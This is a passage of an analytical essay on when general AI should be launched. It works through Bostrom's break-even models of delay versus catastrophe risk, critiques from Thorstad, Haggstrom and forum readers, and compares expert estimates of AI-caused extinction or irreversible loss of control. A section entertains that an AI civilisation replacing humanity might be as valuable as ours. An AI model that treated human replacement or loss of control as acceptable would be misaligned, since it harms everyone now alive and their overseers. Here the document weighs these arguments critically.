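Some of Bostrom's other versions raise the threshold and others lower it. The largest change comes from assuming that life after launch is twice as good, because each year of delay then also postpones the better life by a year. With 3 percent discounting and a 20 percent risk, the threshold rises to 2.9 points a year at Bostrom's death rate and 1.5 points at the actual one (author's arithmetic).

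Doubling the quality of life is a large assumption. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, unlimited income raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. With log utility, doubling that value would take a 400-fold rise in consumption (author's arithmetic). Better health could add more than income, especially for people in pain, but the gain would have to be very large for everyone's quality of life to double.

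Bostrom then assumes that extra years of life, like extra income, are worth less the more a person already has. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Added to the version with doubled quality of life, this change raises the best wait from zero to 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. With no safety progress, however, launching at a 50 percent risk is still the best choice in the model.

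Narrow AI matters most if it can lower the death rate during the delay. Bostrom's model assumes the death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old once developers could launch general AI. The table below uses a scenario in which they could launch it today. In this scenario, safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

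| Death rate during the wait | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled, to 5% a year | 3 months | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Unchanged, at 2.5% a year | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.07% a year | 5 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 0.07% a year, lower discount rate | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

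The lower discount rate is 1.5 percent a year, and the other rows use 3 percent. At a 20 percent risk and a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait is only 1.3 years even when almost nobody dies during it, because most of the safety gains come early in the scenario and waiting still postpones a better life.

The prospect of a cure can justify a longer wait. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Most of them could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so they could accept waiting that long for safer AI. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than the risk over ten years at current death rates.

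He doubts that AI will lower death rates quickly before general AI arrives, since new medicines need long clinical trials and then time to spread worldwide. But those obstacles would also slow medicines developed by general AI, which his model assumes would work from the day of launch. A superintelligence might run better trials or need fewer of them, but regulators would have to trust it first.

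One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary biotechnology is to extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years, although he admits this could change his conclusion. The reader also asked about cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in either would lengthen the optimal delay for people now alive. He thinks longevity research has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is one more reason to put any pause as late as possible.

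A late pause also improves safety more in his model, because researchers can study the actual system. In the scenario above, a 20 percent risk falls by about six points in the first four months and another 3.5 points in the following year. After that, research removes only about 0.5 points a year. That is far below the 2.2-point threshold based on the death rate Bostrom uses, but only slightly below the 0.6-point threshold based on the actual death rate (author's arithmetic, without discounting).

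Bostrom therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it. If general AI were ten years away with a 20 percent risk, and ordinary safety research reduced that risk by 5 percent a year, the best strategy in his model would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This advice depends partly on the 2.5 percent death rate, which overstates how many people would die during the ten years of waiting.

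### Who benefits from an early launch?

The threshold varies widely with age. A healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a year, so they lose almost nothing from a one-year delay, and their threshold is slightly below zero at any level of AI risk. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to reduce a 20 percent AI risk by 3.9 percentage points to break even (author's arithmetic). The old and the sick therefore have reason to want an earlier launch.

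People whose lives are going badly also have more reason to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favor launching sooner. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

On an opposing view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", years beyond about 70 add little to a life. Old people would then gain little from a launch, while a failed launch would take most of a young person's expected years. It would therefore be better to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age is unpleasant mainly for reasons that superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

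### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, and many readers objected to the person-affecting view. One argued that, under this view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments focus mostly on their present citizens, and spend much more on them than on containing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. The reader replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether humanity ends, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died.

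The reader's argument is stronger. Governments do neglect the distant future, which is a reason to give future people less weight, but the model gives them none. Even a small weight can change the result, because extinction would prevent a very large number of lives.

Another reader argued from the footnote about the fraction of people who die. If p can mean either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who certainly die, then under the simple model it is acceptable to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, since the survivors of the killing could rebuild.

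Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as the declining value of extra years. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

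These replies defend the simple model better than they defend the approach. The reader pointed out that the later models also allow large risks. In the undiscounted model, a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 5 percent a year leads to a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. The argument about inequality counts against the certain deaths, but it does not make a 32 percent chance of extinction more acceptable. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is also weaker when the people launching the technology believe that it may well kill everyone.

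The same reader suspected that the rule would never reach its launch date. If the best wait today is three years, and people a year from now also have 40 years left on average, their best wait might be three years as well. But the risk will have fallen by then, so the remaining wait will be two years. In Bostrom's undiscounted model with 10 percent yearly safety progress, society should launch once the risk falls to about 18.6 percent, regardless of when it does the calculation. At the actual death rate, the figure is about 6 percent (author's arithmetic). Waiting can go on forever only if the risk stops falling while it is still too high for a launch. At the actual death rate and a 3 percent discount rate, a risk stuck above about 18 percent would always justify another year of waiting. Without discounting, that threshold would be far higher.

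Bostrom worries that people may put off a frightening decision each time the date arrives. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors may have the same preference. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about things that aren't measured in years of healthy life. They want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed, but said that caring about children favours a later launch while caring about elderly parents favours an earlier one. The paper suggests that these two roughly cancel. He left concern about the world ending to an analysis of extinction risk.

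The two wishes cancel only if people care about relatives who are already alive. A wish for grandchildren who have not been born has no matching wish to offset it. One reader estimated how much such wishes might matter by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and people still expect to live about 1,000 more years. Every wait in the undiscounted table becomes at least four years, or at least 28 years if people would give up half of their life expectancy. This partly answers Bostrom's case for speed, since the people making the sacrifice would still expect far longer lives than anyone has today. But the extra waiting gains nothing if safety research makes no progress.

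Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* makes the harshest criticism. It argues that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a 1,000-year life, and that it would be paternalistic to say they misunderstand their own interests. Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

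Haggstrom's claim about what people would accept is a guess, and he cites no survey. The value of a life-year comes from people's choices about small risks, which imply that they would trade some risk for extra years. But those choices involve familiar dangers and a few decades of life, so they are weak evidence of how much risk people would accept for a 1,000-year life.

He also accuses Bostrom of avoiding responsibility for the paper's conclusions. The calculations favour an early launch, he argues, but Bostrom can answer any objection by saying that he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Bostrom does write that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could go wrong.

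Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong. He does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. On consent, he said that the patient in his surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper to support speeding up AI, Bostrom called that plausible.

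Haggstrom's strongest example is that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the model at a 95 percent risk. This depends on the constant death rate. With a death rate of 0.76 percent a year, waiting one year is better than launching now whenever the risk is above about 91 percent, even with no discounting of the future and no progress on safety (author's arithmetic: 1 − 0.0714/0.76). At a 50 percent risk, with no discounting or safety progress, launching now is still optimal in the corrected model, so the correction does not resolve his complaint about consent.

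## How much would the catastrophe destroy?

The base value of 240 years of consumption assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone now alive and that only their loss counts. If the catastrophe spares most people, the value at stake is smaller and the break-even risk reduction is higher. Counting people not yet born makes the value at stake larger, possibly by a factor of millions. Figures in this section without a credited source are the author's arithmetic.

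### Catastrophes that leave survivors

If the catastrophe kills one person in ten, V falls from 240 to 24 and the threshold is ten times higher. If it kills nobody but makes everyone poorer, V is the lost income. A 10 percent loss lasting 40 years amounts to 4 years of consumption, or 4.2 with log utility, because each dollar lost reduces utility slightly more than the last. The threshold is then nearly 60 times higher than for extinction.

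The curvature of utility, γ, matters more when the loss of income is larger. Halving everyone's income for 40 years is a welfare loss worth 28 years of consumption with log utility, 40 if γ is 2 and 60 if γ is 3. That last loss is as bad as the death of a quarter of the population.

The table applies the simple formula, with log utility, to three delays from earlier sections. The first is a ten-year delay that forgoes half of a 1 percent level gain, at a cost of 0.05. The second is a one-year delay at Sytsma's median cost of 0.6. The third is a ten-year delay that forgoes half of eight percentage points of extra growth, at a cost of 14. Costs are in years of consumption, and thresholds are in percentage points.

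| Catastrophe | V | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.6 | Cost 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies | 240 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| One in ten dies | 24 | 0.21 | 2.5 | 58 |
| One in a hundred dies | 2.4 | 2.1 | 25 | impossible |
| Income is halved for 40 years | 28 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 51 |
| Income is 10% lower for 40 years | 4.2 | 1.2 | 14 | impossible |
| One in ten dies and survivors' income is halved for 40 years | 49 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 29 |

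If growth forecasts of that size are right, only the risk of near-extinction can justify the third delay. The first delay sacrifices so little that even the risk of a disaster killing one person in a hundred could justify it.

A forecast of "catastrophe" usually covers several of these outcomes, so V should be an average across them. If one catastrophe in five would kill everyone and the rest would kill one person in ten, the average is 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 24, or about 67. Using 240 for that forecast would understate the threshold by a factor of 3.6.

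### Comparing lost lives with lost income

Most economic research on catastrophes counts only lost income. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) also count deaths, which they convert into the fall in everyone's consumption that would do the same harm. They assume that a life is worth 7 times a person's lifetime consumption, close to Jones's figure of 6.

With a curvature of 2, a death is then as bad as a lasting 88 percent fall in that person's consumption. A disaster that kills 5 percent of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. If it kills 10 percent, the equivalent fall is 41 percent, and the disaster does more than six times as much harm as a 10 percent fall in everyone's consumption. With a curvature of 4, killing 10 percent is equivalent to a 31 percent fall.

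The simple formula breaks down for a catastrophe this large. Multiplying 10 percent by 7 implies that people would give up 70 percent of their consumption to prevent those deaths, but they would stop at 41 percent because each further cut hurts more. Martin and Pindyck point out that applying the usual value of a life to every American gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of US output. They conclude that adding up individual values overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake.

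They also estimate what people would pay to remove two threats, pandemics and deep recessions. To remove the threat of a pandemic that strikes about every 50 years and kills 4 percent of people on average, people would give up around 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. Without the threat of recessions, that amount would be about 40 percent smaller. Correctly valuing the prevention of one threat therefore requires accounting for the other.

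The direction of that interaction depends on how the value of a life is assumed to vary with consumption. Martin and Pindyck make it a fixed multiple of consumption, so a death does more harm when people are poor. In Jones's formula, poorer people would pay a smaller share of their income to avoid the same risk, and the threat of recessions would lower the amount people would pay. Adding the two losses, as in the last row of the table, is probably accurate enough for an AI catastrophe that both kills people and wrecks the economy.

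### Why extinction may be worse than the same number of deaths

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Both mean about 820 million expected deaths. If only people alive today count and the survivors also lose income, the certain disaster is worse. A 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 24 years of consumption per person, while killing one in ten people and halving the survivors' income is equivalent to losing 49.

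Many people nevertheless think extinction is much worse. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. The second kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it many times worse. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries, whereas after the second there would be no more people, science or music, and projects that earlier generations had left unfinished would never be completed.

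Only some of these reasons depend on the value of creating new people. Someone writing a dictionary, restoring a forest or passing on a language relies on others to continue the work, and extinction would defeat their purpose even if possible people have no claim to exist. So a person who counts only the living can still put V above 240.

### Counting the next thousand years

A modest way to include future people is to assume the population stays at today's 8.2 billion for a thousand years, with lives about as good as ours. That is around 100 billion lifetimes of 80 years. Extinction now would then destroy 1,000 years of life, instead of 40, for each person alive today, so V is 1,000 × 6, or 6,000 years of consumption.

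Every threshold falls by a factor of 25 if the loss from delay stays the same. A one-year delay that loses 0.6 years of consumption breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The death-rate threshold was 0.76 points a year if general AI would end all deaths. It falls to 0.03 points a year if each person who dies during the delay loses 40 years of life.

The calculation also quantifies Parfit's intuition. A 10 percent chance of extinction now carries an expected loss of 600 years of consumption per living person. If a tenth of people were instead certain to die and the population recovered steadily over a century, the loss would be 30 years, one-twentieth as large.

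Future people can also lose from a delay. In the growth example, the delayed economy ends up 40 percent behind. If it stays behind for the whole thousand years, the loss rises from 14 to 398 years of consumption, and the threshold is 6.6 points, slightly higher than when only the living counted. If both economies eventually reach the same limit and the gap closes within 40 years, the loss stays near 14 years and the threshold falls to 0.23 points. Including future people therefore strengthens the case for delay only if the delayed economy eventually catches up. That seems likely, because growth of 8 or 10 percent a year could not last a thousand years.

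At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a thousand years count for about as much as 100 undiscounted years, so V is 600.

### A delay of ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts the lives in a far longer future. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹.

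Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

If the future would last T years at a constant value, a delay of D years loses a fraction D / T of it, and a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe loses an expected 0.01 of it. The two losses are equal when D = 0.01 × T, which is 10 million years if T is a billion. For a one-year delay with the same T, the break-even risk reduction is one in a billion. The break-even point depends on how long the future lasts but not on how many people live in it, because a larger population increases both losses in proportion.

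Bostrom assumes that value adds up, so that a happy life counts for as much among trillions of others as it would alone, though he thinks it is enough if a significant part of what matters adds up this way. He also applies no discount for time. He says some discounting would not change his conclusion, but it would greatly change how much delay a given cut in risk justifies. With a constant discount rate, the break-even risk reduction for each year of delay roughly equals that rate. At 1 percent a year, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year, and at 0.1 percent, about ten years. The same cut justifies a delay of 10 million years only if the rate is about one ten-millionth of a percent. The argument also assumes that creating happy people is good, that the catastrophe would leave nothing valuable behind, and that humanity would otherwise survive for a very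 long time. Critics dispute all three.

### Do possible people have a claim to exist?

The person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who is never conceived loses nothing. Bostrom considers this view in the same paper. If nobody now alive would live to see the settlement of space, extinction takes about 40 years from each person, a loss he puts in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. The base case of 240 counts the loss this way. If some living people might survive to enjoy that future, they have far more to lose from both extinction and delay, and the view then puts more weight on speed. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence analyzes this second case.

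The view has an awkward consequence, which follows from a footnote in the 2003 paper. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people are born. On this view, a policy that left everyone in 2200 poor and sick would harm none of them, because without it they would not exist. Most people think such a policy would be wrong, which suggests that future people matter at least somewhat.

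If people not yet born get a tenth of the weight of the living, counting only a thousand years, V rises from 240 to 816 and the threshold falls by a factor of 3.4. With Bostrom's billion years, even a weight of one thousandth would leave V in the millions. Whether people not yet born get any weight therefore matters more than whether that weight is small or full.

### What if AI civilisation replaces ours?

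Effective altruists often use Bostrom's argument to support delaying AI. One objection from within the movement is that the argument suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could end all complex life, but an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation across the galaxy. A utilitarian who cares equally about all minds has no reason to prefer human ones. The usual case for delay would then need a non-utilitarian premise, such as a special concern for the human species.

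A utilitarian could instead argue that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no welfare, or that they might have goals that produce suffering. Those who raise the objection grant this but reply that advocates of delay rarely argue for such claims, and that an AI civilisation might just as well turn out better than ours.

Suppose an AI civilisation has a 50 percent chance of being conscious and, if conscious, is as good as a human one. Its expected value is then half that of a human civilisation, which lowers V in the thousand-year case from 6,000 to 3,120. Conscious AIs would have to be twice as well off as the humans they replaced for the expected loss of future value to be zero. Not knowing how good an AI civilisation would be is no reason to assume it would be as good as ours, because AIs that share none of our concerns could fill the galaxy with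 things that nobody would call good. Still, anyone who relies on billions of future lives to justify a delay should say how much of that value an AI successor would keep. The deaths of people now alive are part of the loss whatever the answer.

### If other dangers keep the future short

Thorstad's objection accepts Bostrom's ethics and questions how long humanity would survive. Suppose each century of human life has value v, and the chance of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

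v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, while at 0.1 percent it is worth nearly a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, with later risks unchanged, adds f × v, where v is the value of one century, so even removing all of the risk adds no more than one century's value. Thorstad notes the odd result that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to treat prevention as overwhelmingly important. Suppose someone has a 20 percent chance of dying every day. Protecting them today is worth almost any effort if the danger lasts for a weekend, but much less if it lasts for a year, because they will almost certainly die anyway.

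In this model, the value at stake in a catastrophe this century is v / r. The table converts that into years of consumption per living person, assuming constant population and quality of life.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected future | V | Threshold for a delay costing 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 500 years | 3,000 | 0.02 points |
| 2% | 5,000 years | 30,000 | 0.002 points |
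| 0.2% | 50,000 years | 300,000 | 0.0002 points |

So Thorstad's argument defeats the ten-million-year exchange rate but does not bring V back down to 240. Even at a 20 percent risk per century, counting future people makes the stakes 12 times larger than in the base case.

Thorstad considers several ways to justify the larger numbers. If each century is more valuable than the last, with value growing as the square of time, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 centuries. The most promising justification is a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls to a very low level. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent per century, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If it lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad examines hopes that humanity will become wiser, or rich enough to spend heavily on safety,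 and finds neither convincing. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that three common errors also inflate estimates of the value of prevention.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period. One reader, responding to *Summary*, Harris's (2023) plain-language explanation of the paper, objected that AI is the main reason most people expect such a period to end. Another doubted that a 10 percent risk per century could last forever, because an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat. A third replied that expecting AI to remove nearly all risk for the rest of time is wishful thinking.

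The post *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a more general criticism. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, which the Stern Review on climate change used, leaves less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The post argues that nobody should be that confident that humanity will die out. People face the danger of nuclear war every year, but they may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligence only once. The post gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If that chance is 5 percent and survival would last a billion years, a one-point cut in risk is again worth a delay of 500,000 years. Uncertainty about r therefore restores most of Bostrom's conclusion, because the cases with long futures contribute most of the average. However, the decision then depends almost entirely on a scenario that is probably false.

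As in the earlier example of nuclear weapons, a delay also prolongs any other dangers that safe general AI would end. Suppose those dangers carry a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, the initial risk from AI is 10 percent, and the future after a successful launch is so valuable that lost income and individual deaths hardly count. Each year of delay then has to cut the AI risk by about 0.2 points to break even, so a one-point cut justifies a delay of only about five years. The 20 percent figure is probably too high, since Thorstad notes that people who give such estimates attribute much of the danger to AI itself. If the other dangers carry a 2 percent risk per century instead, a one-point cut justifies a delay of about 55 years.

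## How likely do experts say an AI catastrophe is?

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, partly because the people who gave them disagree about AI and partly because they answered different questions. Some estimated the chance that everyone dies, others the chance that people permanently lose control of AI or that a disaster kills a million people. Some estimates cover this decade and others this century. The break-even calculation requires the chance of catastrophe if general AI launches now, and few published estimates are for that scenario.

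### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results. The 2,778 participants, 15 percent of those contacted, had published at one of six leading conferences and journals. They considered a future in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes. They gave the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

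Each researcher also answered one of three questions about extinction. The most quoted one had no time limit and asked how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Another 655 people answered a version limited to the next 100 years. Their mean was 14.4 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

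The remaining 661 were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This is one of several ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than the broader outcome. Yet 51 percent of this group gave it at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for the broader question, and the median was 10 percent instead of 5. Different people answered each version, but the difference shows how much the wording affected the answers.

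AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 percent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. The median answer to the question that gave no date was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

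The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few percent of respondents change their minds.

Other samples give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the undated question to an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are probably already worried. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 percent from 241 AI models asked the same question. The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are not independent.

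### Why the mean is higher than the median

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the spread of the December 2024 answers. A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less, half at 10 percent or less, and a quarter at 25 percent or more. For example, five answers of 0, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent would match this spread, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.2 percent. The 55 percent answer contributes 11 percentage points of that mean. Because no answer can be below zero, low answers can't pull the mean down as far as high answers can pull it up.

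The median describes a typical respondent, but the mean suits the break-even calculation better if every respondent is equally likely to be right. The expected loss is the risk times the value at stake, so averaging everyone's expected losses is the same as using the average risk. But the mean gives a careless answer of 55 percent as much weight as a careful one. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, perhaps because the arguments persuaded them, or because worried people think about the subject more.

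### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also ran the growth survey described earlier, recruited superforecasters and experts for a tournament held from June to October 2022, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among the 88 superforecasters, 3 percent among the AI experts, and 4.75 percent among 15 specialists in existential risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million.

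FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a newer panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. If AI progress is slow until 2030, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

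FRI also brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, said 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, said 0.12 percent.

### Estimates by individuals

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates by well-known people and notes that they define "doom" differently. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, puts it above 95 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI whose goals conflict with ours would cause an existential catastrophe within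 about a century. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without everyone dying.

Experts often give a numerical probability for a vaguely described outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It also quotes the 2023 estimate by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, of a 20 percent probability "that it turns out catastrophic". Neither quotation specifies when the catastrophe would happen or how many people would die.

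Several people gave more specific estimates in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave 10 percent, potentially also within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave about 50 percent with no date.

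*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, at 46 percent. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." That is a reason for alarm, but loss of control is a different event from everyone dying, so the calculation cannot use this risk as the chance of extinction.

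*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, whose plan for a ten-year delay appeared earlier. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. The takeoff is the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

### Which catastrophe, and by when?

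The table puts the main estimates side by side. FRI's figures are medians.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
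| FRI, tournament | superforecasters, AI experts, 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | 0.38%, 3% |
| FRI, collaboration | sceptics, concerned experts | existential catastrophe | by 2100 | 0.12%, 20% |
| FRI, 2026 panel | experts | more than 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Ord | himself, 2020 | existential catastrophe | about 100 years | 10% |
| L.A. Times | Hubinger, 2026 | extinction | 10 years | more than 10% |
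| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | AI Futures Project, 2026 | irreversible loss of control | 1.5-year takeoff | 75% |

Six of the eight rows contain a figure between 10 and 20 percent, but those figures describe different dangers. If the chance of extinction were 10 percent in every decade, it would be 65 percent over a century (author's arithmetic: 1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all the danger came from a single launch in the next few years, the chance would be the same for the decade and the century. Someone who gives 10 percent for this century may therefore agree completely, or hardly at all, with someone who gives 10 percent for this decade.

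Some definitions of catastrophe are much milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. If governments and companies carry on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is one person in 8,200, so at the base value of 240 years of consumption per life, the loss is about 11 days of consumption per person, and $100 billion is about $12 per person (author's arithmetic). Multiplying those probabilities by 240 years of consumption would overstate the loss by a factor of thousands.

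Most of the estimates also allow for the possibility that nobody builds general AI. A commenter on Hanania's article noted that some of the optimistic forecasters probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. FRI's 2026 panel gave even odds that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose someone gives a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but only a 50 percent chance that anyone builds general AI by then. If narrow AI carries no risk of extinction, their estimate implies a 6 percent risk from a launch. The figures from Williams and the AI Futures Project need less adjustment, because they are already conditional on nobody slowing down.

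### How good are the forecasters?

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 until then, so the available evidence of forecasters' accuracy comes from easier questions. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent in 2026 on a test of hard programming problems. FRI concluded from newer results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a better record for a group that made predictions about 2025. The group's combined forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

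People who underestimate AI progress can still judge its danger correctly. For example, they could be wrong about how soon AI will write good code but right that people will control it. But underestimating progress does make slow-progress forecasts less reliable, and FRI's experts gave much lower risks for a world of slow progress.

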